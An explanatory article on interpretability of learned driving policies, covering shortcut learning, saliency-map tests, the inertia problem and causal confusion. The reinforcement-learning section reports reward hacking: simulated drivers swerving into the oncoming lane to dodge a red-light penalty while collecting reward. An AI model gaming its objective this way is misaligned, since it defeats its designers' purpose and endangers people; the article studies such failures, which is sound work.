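# Why the learned behaviour of AI systems, such as cars at traffic lights, is hard to explain

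## How a system acquires behaviour that nobody programmed

Most modern artificial intelligence systems, including those that recognise faces, hold conversations and steer cars, acquire their behaviour through machine learning. Engineers choose a flexible mathematical function and run an automatic procedure that adjusts it to match examples more closely or earn more reward. This process also produces habits that no engineer intended. A self-driving car may brake on an empty road, wait at a green light, or stop at a stop sign only when another car is near the junction. Because nobody wrote these habits into the system, even the people who built it often need experiments to find out where they came from.

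Researchers study this problem under the names interpretability and explainable AI. Driving is an unusually clear example because the traffic code specifies what a car should do at a red light, so any departure from it is easy to see.

### Written rules and learned policies

A programmer who wants a car to obey traffic lights can write a rule that makes it stop at the line if the light is red. The rule is at a known place in the program. If the car runs a red light, the programmer can check whether the rule ran, what colour the program had recorded, and whether another rule overrode it.

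A learned system has a policy, a function shaped by training that turns what the system senses into what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Even small policies have a lot of them. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated drivers with about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth the size of the policy in Gigaflow, the earlier system on which they modelled their work. These networks received lists of nearby vehicles, lane lines and light colours, so they did not have to interpret camera images. No single parameter means "stop at red", and what the network does at a red light results from thousands of parameters acting together.

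How far learning replaces written rules depends on the car's design. A modular system splits driving into stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the usual five: sensing, perception (finding lanes, vehicles and lights), prediction of what others will do, planning (choosing the car's path and speed), and control of the wheel and pedals. Some stages may be learned networks, but people define what passes between them, so an engineer can read the records and see that perception reported "green" when the lamp was red. However, one misread lamp can cause errors in every later stage. The stages also lose information, since a detector that outputs only a box and the label "pedestrian" drops everything else about the scene.

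End-to-end driving replaces the stages with one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that goes from sensor data to a path or to driving commands. The idea dates to 1989, when ALVINN, an experimental road-following system, turned a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarse laser scan into a steering direction through 29 intermediate units. Much recent work lies between the two designs. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes modular end-to-end systems, in which perception, prediction and planning remain distinguishable parts but engineers train them together towards a shared objective. An engineer can then inspect what the perception part detected, but it is harder to explain why the planning part responded to it as it did.

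### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record people driving and cut the recording into moments. Each moment pairs a situation $s_i$ (what the sensors registered) with an action $a_i$ (what the human did). The network computes its own action for $s_i$, the training procedure measures the gap between that action and the human's, and it nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. It repeats this over the whole collection, many times. The objective is

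$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ stands for all its parameters, $N$ is the number of recorded moments and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch, for instance the squared difference between two steering angles. The formula contains no traffic lights, no law and no collisions, only the distance between two actions.

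Xu and colleagues identify several weaknesses in learning from human demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive to collect, the recordings sometimes contain bad driving, and rare, dangerous events hardly appear in them. Once a policy makes a small error, the car enters a situation that no human driver recorded, where its next error is likely to be larger. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), engineers at the company comma.ai addressed this last problem by training the policy in a simulator built from real driving data, so that it experienced the consequences of its own actions before they put it on real roads.

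Reinforcement learning needs no human driver to copy. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and collects a number at each step: positive for outcomes the designers want and negative for those they do not. Training then makes actions that led to higher totals more likely. In the standard form, which Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, set out, the goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time:

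$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

Sisask and colleagues published their rewards in full. A simulated driver earned 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint on its route. It lost points for collisions, more at higher speed, and up to 1 point for crossing a stop line while the light was red. Small terms discouraged harsh acceleration and encouraged keeping to the lane. The researchers varied the size of most terms from driver to driver, so a driver whose red-light penalty was 0.05 lost a fifth as many points for running a light as it gained for reaching one waypoint. One of their two networks was trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving in little more than a week.

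When the researchers tested the trained policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, it behaved in ways that appear nowhere on the list. It stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching. This was probably because they had chosen not to penalise failing to stop, since their map merged stop signs with the much more common yield signs. They also inspected 110 traffic light violations by hand. Most arose because they and CARLA defined running a red light differently. In about 16 per cent, the car had swung into the oncoming lane to go round the stop line, which spanned only the lane entering the junction. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system collects the reward as written but defeats its purpose.

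Neither explanation is complete, even though the gap in the reward list is easy to see. Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations, although as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, its makers had modelled the lights and the penalty in much the same way. Gigaflow also had a larger network, different maps and a different training set-up. The loophole made the trick possible, but some other factor, still unidentified, determined which of the two systems used it.

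Commercial and research systems can combine imitation and reinforcement. Xu and colleagues regard imitation as the way to give a policy basic competence and reinforcement as the way to refine it. A habit in a car trained with both may come from the recordings, the rewards, or an interaction between the two.

### Why a good score does not settle what the system learned

Suppose engineers train a policy by imitation on 10,000 recorded approaches to red lights in a busy city. In 9,900 of them the recorded car was following another car, which stopped. In the other 100 it was first in line. Two rules fit these recordings well:

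- stop when the lamp is red;
- stop when the car ahead stops.

The lamp rule matches the human driver every time and the follow-the-leader rule 99 per cent of the time. Fresh recordings from the same streets will give about the same scores, so the usual check, testing on examples held back from training, barely distinguishes the rules. If the recorded car was never first in line, the check cannot distinguish them at all. More recordings of rush-hour traffic would not help. The rules lead to different behaviour on a quiet road at night or behind a driver who ignores the signal, where a car using the follow-the-leader rule drives through the red light.

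*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task by shape, by counting white pixels or by position. It scored well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects to other corners, which showed that it had relied on position.

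Sometimes the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink would have helped any network trained on those pictures. The paper is mainly about a different problem, underspecification, in which a training procedure can return many networks that score equally well on held-back examples, and nothing in the procedure picks among them. The researchers trained networks for medical imaging, language and other tasks several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values. The resulting networks scored alike on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests that probed particular weaknesses.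 The training data therefore cannot fully explain what a network learned, because another network trained on the same data can learn something else.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training strings: accept any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, or accept only strings whose brackets nest properly, as in ordinary writing. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which pass the counting rule and fail the nesting rule. The networks fell into distinct groups: one counted, one checked nesting, and a small third group looked only at the first bracket. The number of layers, the training settings and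 the random seed all affected which group a network was likely to fall into. Bracket strings are very different from traffic, but the experiment shows that networks with near-perfect scores on the same task had learned at least three different rules.

Driving benchmarks have the same weakness. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), several groups have warned that strong scores can come from shortcuts that need no view of the current traffic. NAVSIM, a benchmark drawn from recorded drives, excludes near-trivial scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed. A score can also leave out the behaviour in question. In an experiment for *DriveZero* (2026), researchers added a reward for obeying traffic lights, and the rate at which their policy ran red lights fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent. Because the benchmark did not count red-light violations, all six of its scores were higher for the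 version that ran more red lights.

### Three things a "why" can ask for

If a car stops at a red light and stays there for twelve seconds after the light turns green, there are three kinds of answer to the question of why it did that.

The cue is the feature of the situation on which the behaviour depends. To find it, engineers replay the scene, changing one item at a time. The car still waits when they remove the van across the junction but goes when they remove the man standing on the kerb, so the man is the cue.

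The mechanism is the computation inside the network that turns the cue into an action. Perhaps a group of units responds to upright shapes near the edge of the road, and their signal lowers the planned speed at a later layer. If so, weakening that signal should make the car drive on while the man is still standing there.

The training cause is whatever in the data, objective or procedure made the system acquire the behaviour. Perhaps many of the recordings came from streets around a school, where people on the kerb usually stepped out and the human drivers waited for them.

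One kind of answer settles little about the others. An engineer who knows that the man on the kerb triggers the wait still has to know the mechanism to tell whether a signpost of the same height would trigger it too. Even an engineer who knows both the trigger and the mechanism may not know whether the remedy is different recordings or a penalty for needless delay. The suspected cue may also be wrong. In causal confusion, a policy learns to act on something that accompanies the right action in the data but is not the reason for it, in which case the man may have nothing to do with the wait.

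The split has a precedent in the study of animals. In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about any behaviour: its function, its evolution, the mechanism that produces it, and its development during the individual's life. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these questions to machines, where development becomes the question of which data and engineering methods produced the behaviour. The cue is a separate question here because engineers can often find it by changing the scene, without examining the network's internals.

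### Who is asking

A designer needs all three answers, especially the training cause, because fixing the behaviour usually means changing the data or the rewards and training again.

A safety driver, who sits in a test car ready to take over, needs far less explanation than a designer but needs it immediately. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which security researchers at McAfee stuck a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 and accelerated. A message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have been enough for a driver to know to brake, but a designer could not have learned from it why the tape made the car read a 3 as an 8. Timing also limits how useful such messages are. In one study that Atakishiyev and colleagues cite, drivers who had four seconds' warning reacted faster than drivers who had seven, but took over less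 well.

The deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use, may have bought the car from someone else and be unable to retrain it, but it can decide where and when the car runs. To do that, it needs a description of the cue in terms of streets, weather and hours, and it needs to know roughly how often the cue occurs.

A regulator has to judge whether an incident was a one-off or a defect in every car that runs the same software, and it needs evidence that an outsider can check. Researchers illustrate the difficulty with the "Molly problem", in which a driverless car with nobody inside hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. Of 296 people who answered a survey about the case, 97 per cent expected the car's software to detect that it had hit someone. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that only an accurate log of the car's actions and the explanations for them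 could then show what happened.

### Faithful explanations and how to test them

Many explanations of learned systems are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the system has decided, for instance by drawing a heat map over the parts of a camera image that seem to have mattered. Other systems have explanatory parts built in. Either kind of explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the action, but an explanation can sound sensible without being faithful. "It stopped because the light was red" is a sensible account of the follow-the-leader car, and passengers would have no grounds to doubt it in 99 of 100 rush-hour stops, but it is false in all of them.

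Watching the car more closely will not expose the error, because observing is different from intervening. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a garden sprinkler and a slippery pavement. Someone who notices that the sprinkler is on also learns something about the season, and so about the chance of rain, but someone who switches it on does not. The probability of a slippery pavement is therefore different in the two situations, written $p(s \mid d)$ for observing the sprinkler setting $d$ and $p(s \mid \mathrm{do}(d))$ for imposing it. Red lamps and stopped cars occur together in city traffic, just as running sprinklers and dry weather do.

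A counterfactual test changes one thing, in the scene or inside the network, and checks whether the behaviour changes. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce a simple case in which removing a pedestrian from an image switched a driving model's output from "Stop" to "Go". *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports such tests on a car in the CARLA simulator. When the researchers changed a green light to red in the planner's input, the car braked before the stop line. When they removed the traffic-light input, its driving score fell from 95.30 to 49.74. This is good evidence that the light mattered, but the input was a colour label straight from the simulator, so the test did not cover the car's ability to recognise a traffic light. Removing the stop-sign input lowered the score only to 94.91. The researchers took this as a sign that the input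 was unimportant to the plan, but the car may still have responded to stop signs, since the same information may have reached the planner through the camera and laser features.

The test can also show that a policy is less safe than it looks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared how driving policies plan with and without a pedestrian, using 246 recorded scenes. Where the pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9 per cent of the responses were genuine avoidance, and for every policy the median change in planned distance was at most 8 centimetres. Some policies looked safe because they planned short distances with or without the pedestrian. These were open-loop tests, in which the plan never affects what the policy senses next. A closed-loop test, where the car's own movement changes the scene as it does on a road, might show a late reaction that does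 not appear in a single plan.

Changes inside the network need to be interpreted just as carefully. In the bracket experiment, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found internal signals that predicted, from ordinary strings alone, which networks would follow the nesting rule on new strings. When the researchers switched off the parts that produced these signals, they found that some had been holding the rule back rather than carrying it out.

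## Nvidia's 2016 car and the heat maps made to explain it

In 2016 the chip maker Nvidia was testing a car on roads in Monmouth County, New Jersey, that had learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. Will Knight (2017), senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, wrote about the car in April 2017 in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*. He asked what would happen if such a car one day crashed into a tree or "sat at a green light", and thought even its designers might struggle to find the reason. That month Nvidia's engineers published a method for making heat maps whose bright areas show what the car responded to.

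### A network that only steered

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described the system, which Nvidia later named PilotNet. Its predecessor, a radio-controlled model car, drove down an alley full of junk and crashed about every 20 metres. Nvidia's engineers wanted to avoid listing the things a car should recognise, such as lane markings and guard rails, and writing if-then rules about them.

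Nvidia's engineers mounted three cameras behind the windscreen of a test car and recorded the video together with the driver's steering. They stored the steering as $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, because a straight path has an infinite radius but its $1/r$ is zero. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They kept only the stretches in which the driver was staying in a lane, and increased the proportion of curves in that data.

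To teach the network to correct course when the car drifted, the engineers added pictures from the two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated pictures. They paired each one with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

The network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. The first layer normalises the image and does not change during training. The next five are convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each patch matches. A filter is a 5 by 5 or 3 by 3 grid of adjustable numbers, and the record for one filter is called a feature map. The last three layers are fully connected and combine the feature maps into a single number, the proposed $1/r$. The engineers meant the convolutional layers to find features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but they trained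 all of them together and say that the two jobs are not cleanly divided between the layers.

They tested the network first in a simulator built from about three hours of recorded driving. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and charged six seconds for it:

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{interventions} \times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right) \times 100$$

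If each intervention counts as six seconds, ten interventions in 600 seconds mean that the car steered itself 90 per cent of the time. On real roads the engineers measured this share without counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It was about 98 per cent on a typical drive, which would be one intervention every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles of a divided highway without an intervention.

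The network in the 2016 paper output only steering commands, although Knight's article describes one that also worked the brakes. It computed each command from a single image and was trained only on lane keeping. It could not have held the car at a green light or moved it off, so the question of why it might wait there was hypothetical for this car. Nvidia went on to explain how the network steered.

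### From feature maps to a heat map

Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, compute their map from the responses of the five convolutional layers. For each layer $l$ they average all the feature maps into one, $\bar{A}_l$. They enlarge the average from the top layer to the size of the layer below and multiply the two, point by point, then enlarge the product and multiply again, and so on down:

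$$M_5 = \bar{A}_5, \qquad M_l = \mathrm{enlarge}(M_{l+1}) \times \bar{A}_l \quad \text{for } l = 4, 3, 2, 1$$

Finally they enlarge $M_1$ to the size of the camera image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Because the method multiplies the responses from each layer, a place has to draw a strong response at every level to end up bright. Suppose the kerb scores 0.9 in the top layer and 0.5 in the one below, while a cloud scores 0.1 and 0.8. The kerb comes out at 0.45 and the cloud at 0.08. The product keeps some of the selectivity of the top layer, whose picture of the scene is coarse, and some of the sharpness of the bottom layer, which responds indiscriminately. The method also needs little enough computation to run on the car's own computer.

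This calculation uses neither the three fully connected layers nor the steering command. If someone replaced the weights in those layers with random numbers, the car would veer about, but the heat map for any given image would stay the same. The filters learned what to respond to only through their effect on steering, so a strong response is a reasonable but indirect sign of relevance. It also doesn't show direction, so a parked car that is bright on the heat map might be pushing the steering left or right, or it might have no effect.

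The published maps look sensible. They highlight lane lines, the bases of cars, and grass at the edge of an unmarked road, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. One map highlights a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the engineers knew, never appeared in the training data.

The engineers also tested the heat maps by experiment. They took every pixel above a brightness threshold in the heat map, widened these regions by 30 pixels, and called the result the salient part of the image. They then shifted only the salient part sideways, then only the background, then the whole image, and recorded the network's steering each time. Across 200 images, moving the salient part changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, and moving the background changed it much less.

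This is a counterfactual test in the sense of the previous section, and it is the best evidence in the paper. It supports the claim that the bright regions, taken together, contain most of what determines the steering. It doesn't show which individual objects influence the steering, because the engineers moved all the regions at once. The result would have been the same if a bright bush had no influence and the lane line beside it had a great deal. The engineers also didn't report how much of the image the widened regions covered, or how well a simpler way of choosing regions would have done.

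Nvidia's public claims went further than its engineers' evidence. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2017) quotes Danny Shapiro, then the company's head of automotive, as saying that "we can still explain how the systems make decisions". The engineers had good evidence of which parts of the picture a decision came from, but that does not fully explain how the system made it.

### Bright regions that do nothing

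Nvidia's engineers applied their map to a finished network. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built one into theirs. They reused the design of Nvidia's five convolutional layers, whose output in their version is a grid of 10 by 20 locations, each described by 64 numbers $x_i$. An attention mechanism, itself a small trained network, gives each location a weight $\alpha_i$ and multiplies the location's numbers by it before passing them on:

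$$y = (\alpha_1 x_1,\ \alpha_2 x_2,\ \dots,\ \alpha_{200} x_{200}), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The heat map shows the weights. Unlike Nvidia's map, it shows something used in the computation, since a location with a weight of zero contributes nothing to $y$. Adding attention hardly reduced accuracy. On one of the three datasets, the average steering error on unseen recordings was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for a comparable network without it.

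A large attention weight still does not prove that part of an image influenced the network's output, because later layers may not use it. Kim and Canny compare attention to peripheral vision, which detects things before the eye focuses on them. Their network attended to trees and bushes in the parts of the image where road signs usually stand. To filter out areas that had no real effect, they scattered 500 random points over the attention map, more densely where it was bright, and grouped the points into blobs. Then they blacked out the pixels under one blob at a time and ran the network again. If this made no real difference to the output, they deleted the blob from the map.

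Although the weights came from inside the network, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs were spurious on the two datasets for which they report the figure. A passenger would have mistaken these bright regions for the car's reasons.

The filter can also make errors. It removes one blob at a time, so if the left and right lane lines are each enough to keep the car centred, blacking out either one changes little and both could vanish from the map. The stop-sign experiment in the previous section had a similar weakness. Kim and Canny also describe the criterion in two ways, as an effect on the network's output and as a loss of accuracy. Read strictly, the second would remove a region that pulled the steering in the wrong direction, because blacking it out improves the steering. An engineer looking for a fault would want that region kept.

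The researchers left out every frame in which the car was moving at less than one metre per second, so their data have no bearing on a car that waits too long, either.

### Maps that outlive the network

Kim and Canny tested whether a region matters to the network. A more basic test is whether the map depends on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two versions of it for networks that classify pictures. (A saliency map is a heat map of the kind discussed here.)

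In one version they overwrote a trained network's parameters with random numbers, working from the output down to the input, and redrew the map after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that showed what it had learned should have changed beyond recognition. In the other version they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. Such a network can only memorise which picture got which label, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. Its maps should also look different from those of a properly trained network.

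The gradient, the simplest map, passed. It measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. GradCAM, a coarser map computed at the last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. The maps from both stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed.

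The researchers also tested Integrated Gradients and another method that multiplies the gradient by the image. When they compared the maps with positive and negative signs kept, all correlation with the originals disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the image lets the image show through, whatever the network is doing.

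Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions without a network or training. The two looked very similar. For a network with a single convolutional layer, they could show why. In a uniform area, neighbouring pixels trigger the filter in the same pattern, so the gradient is flat. Along an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map. People who see a bird outlined in the map then assume that the network relied on the bird, because that is what they would have looked at.

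They did not test Nvidia's method, but part of the result follows from how the method works. Randomising PilotNet's layers one at a time, starting from the output, would not change its map for the first three layers, because the map doesn't use them. The effect of randomising the remaining layers is harder to predict. Lane lines, kerbs and the undersides of cars are all strong edges, so an edge detector would mark them too. But it would also have marked the crosswalk line that Nvidia's map left dark, so PilotNet's filters had probably learned to distinguish between edges.

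Later work has questioned how much the randomisation tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures used. In ordinary photographs the object that determines the label is often the only prominent one, so a good map of a trained network and a poor map of a random one can both highlight it. When the researchers built tasks with two objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label, Guided BackProp passed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method ought to meet. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image classifier with built-in maps, still uses it that way, and reports that the maps change a great deal when the network's layers are randomised. A pass shows that the map depends on what the network learned, but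 not that people can read the map correctly.

### Reading a map of a stationary car

Suppose a later car, whose network does control its speed, stays stopped at a green light. An engineer makes a heat map with a method that has passed every test above, and the map shows a bright patch over the traffic light. The map would look the same in each of three cases. The network may be mistaking the light for red because the sun is low. It may be recognising green correctly but be held back by something else, with the light highlighted only because it usually matters. Or it may have learned to wait a few seconds after the light changes, as the cars in its training recordings do.

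The heat map is still useful because it narrows the whole street to one or two candidate cues. The engineer can then alter the lamp in the recording and see whether the car goes. But a map gives only a location and an intensity, so it doesn't show the mechanism behind the behaviour. It shows even less about what in training caused the behaviour, because its calculation doesn't use the training recordings or the objective. A map is also poorly suited to showing an absence. If the car waits because no vehicle ahead has started to move, the map has no patch of the image to highlight for the missing movement.

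Even using a heat map only to find a candidate cue assumes that the engineer will recognise the cue when the map highlights it. The example that made such methods attractive was a classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background, which a heat map exposed. Snow is easy to recognise as a wrong reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when nobody knows what to look for.

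The researchers made faulty networks on purpose. For one, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children below puberty, so that a network trained to judge bone age could use the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag, stripes or blur to a clean picture switched its answer to the matching class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

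When the X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps of faulty networks highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map in which only the tag was bright. But the maps of sound networks, which did not use the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map. So an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the network was using it. Guided BackProp was best at finding the tag but also the most prone to false alarms, as expected of a method that tends to mark whatever stands out. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

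The researchers then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves. Each judged networks that identified dog breeds and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend them for use. Some had been told about possible false signals and others had not. Besides heat maps, the study tried a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced an answer, and a concept method, which measures how far the answer depends on a feature that the user has named in advance. A control group saw only the network's answers. The median ratings were:

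| What people saw | Sound network, not warned | Faulty network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The heat maps helped somewhat. People who saw them rated the faulty network 3, while people who saw only its answers rated it 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the people with heat maps were undecided and had not caught the fault. A warning did not help them at all. The participants were volunteers judging dog pictures, not engineers responsible for a car. A professional with days to work on it would presumably do better, but would also face a fault that is harder to spot than a tag in the corner of an image.

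*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown false signals, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation methods on that task. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the explanations of a faulty and a sound network may differ in ways that a calculation can detect but a person reading a single map would miss.

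Only one median in the study amounted to a rejection, the 2 in the table. It came from people who had been warned and were using explanations based on named concepts. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that the self-driving company Motional has since tried this kind of explanation on its own cars' unexpected stops.

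## The car that stays put when the light turns green

The network in Nvidia's 2016 car only steered, so it could not have kept the car waiting at a green light. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) tested networks that also controlled the throttle and brake. Some of their simulated cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and then stayed there until the test ran out of time. The researchers named this the inertia problem.

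### Thirty thousand frames of standing still

Codevilla and colleagues trained their networks by behaviour cloning in the CARLA simulator. The networks copied a program that had access to the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. Each network received one camera image, a navigation command such as "take the next left" and the car's current speed. The researchers included the speed because a network needs it to learn when to accelerate or brake, and a single image does not show it.

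They tested the networks on 25 routes at each of three levels of traffic, both in the training town and in a new one. A run failed if the car had a serious collision or did not arrive in time. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still, with no throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

Their explanation is that a car with zero speed in the recordings almost always still has zero speed a moment later. Suppose the recordings contain 100 stops at red lights, each 30 seconds long, stored at 10 frames a second. That makes 100 × 30 × 10 = 30,000 frames of a stationary car. In about 100 of them, one for each stop, the driver sets off. A network that answers "stay" whenever the speed is zero is right in the other 29,900:

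$$\frac{29{,}900}{30{,}000} \approx 99.67\%$$

A car driven by this network never moves again after its first stop. A network that used the light could get all 30,000 frames right, but it would have to find a lamp a few pixels wide and tell its colour, and its accuracy on these frames would be only a third of a percentage point higher. The 100 departures make up 0.03 per cent of the 360,000 frames in ten hours of driving, so they hardly affect the average mismatch that training minimises.

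A test on recordings held back from training would show almost nothing wrong. When the human driver in the recording sets off, the network gets that one frame wrong. In the next frame the recorded car is already rolling, so the speed input is above zero and the network outputs "accelerate", matching what the driver did. On the road, no human driver starts the car, so its speed stays at zero. The network then receives nearly the same input again and keeps the car stopped.

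More recordings do not change the ratio. Ten times as many stops give 300,000 stationary frames and 1,000 departures, so "stay" is still right 99.67 per cent of the time. Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and found that the share of runs that failed because of inertia rose with more data. In most conditions, their best results came from 10 hours. They think the extra hours mostly repeated common situations, so the networks fitted those situations too closely.

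The suspected cue is therefore the car's own speed, and the suspected training cause is too many stationary frames in the data and an objective that averages over them. Chance also plays a part. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in the random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often and tended to stop even when there was no danger.

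### Traces of the last action

The driver in the recordings stayed put because the light was red. The car's zero speed was a result of stopping, but it predicted the driver's next action almost as well as the light did. Mistaking such a result for the cause is called causal confusion. According to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), it is common when a policy's input contains traces of earlier actions.

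They illustrate it with two networks that learn to brake from the same recordings. Network A sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Network A can score very well on the recordings by braking when the lamp is lit, because it is lit in practically every frame of braking. On the road, the lamp lights only after the car brakes, and the car brakes only when the lamp is lit, so the car does not brake for a pedestrian. Network B cannot see the lamp, so it has to learn from the pedestrian, and it drives well. This is a thought experiment, but the speed of a stationary car works like the lamp. It is an effect of earlier braking, and the network has learned to keep braking in response to it.

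The example also shows why more input can make driving worse. Let $X$ stand for what the network observes and $A$ for the expert's action. Training on recordings fits $p(A \mid X)$, and any feature that helps to predict $A$ lowers the error, whether or not the expert responds to it. On the road, the network's own actions affect the next $X$, so the policy needs $p(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, the action the expert would take if someone imposed those observations. In the recordings, a lit lamp predicts braking, but an expert would not brake just because someone had wired the lamp to stay lit. The expert would brake if someone stepped into the road. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, getting $p(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ right requires knowing which features the expert actually responds to. Each extra input that contains information about the last action gives the network another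 way to predict the next one without using the road.

They tested the idea on two simulated control problems, a car on a hill and a hopping robot, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained two networks with the same design on the same demonstrations. One received the ordinary observations, and the other also received the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. Both reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. But the network with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well at the tasks themselves or never did. In Pong, it had lower error on the held-back demonstrations but scored lower in play.

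For driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduced results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Wang's group trained the same network with and without a record of the car's past positions. Perplexity here measures error on recordings held back from training, and lower is better.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
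| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the record predicted human driving better but drove worse. The collision figures varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the difference in collisions is less certain than the difference in distance.

### Searching for the real causes

De Haan and colleagues then tried to find out which features the expert had responded to. If a policy receives $n$ separate features, each one either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, so there are $2^n$ possible answers, which they call causal graphs. They used 30 features for Pong, which gives more than a billion graphs. They wrote each graph as a list $G$ of ones and zeros and trained a single network to handle all of them:

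$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([\,X \odot G,\; G\,]\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplying each feature by its own one or zero, which blanks out the features that $G$ excludes. The second $G$ lets the network distinguish a blanked feature from one whose value is zero. The researchers drew the graphs at random during training, so the network learned to act on any subset of the features.

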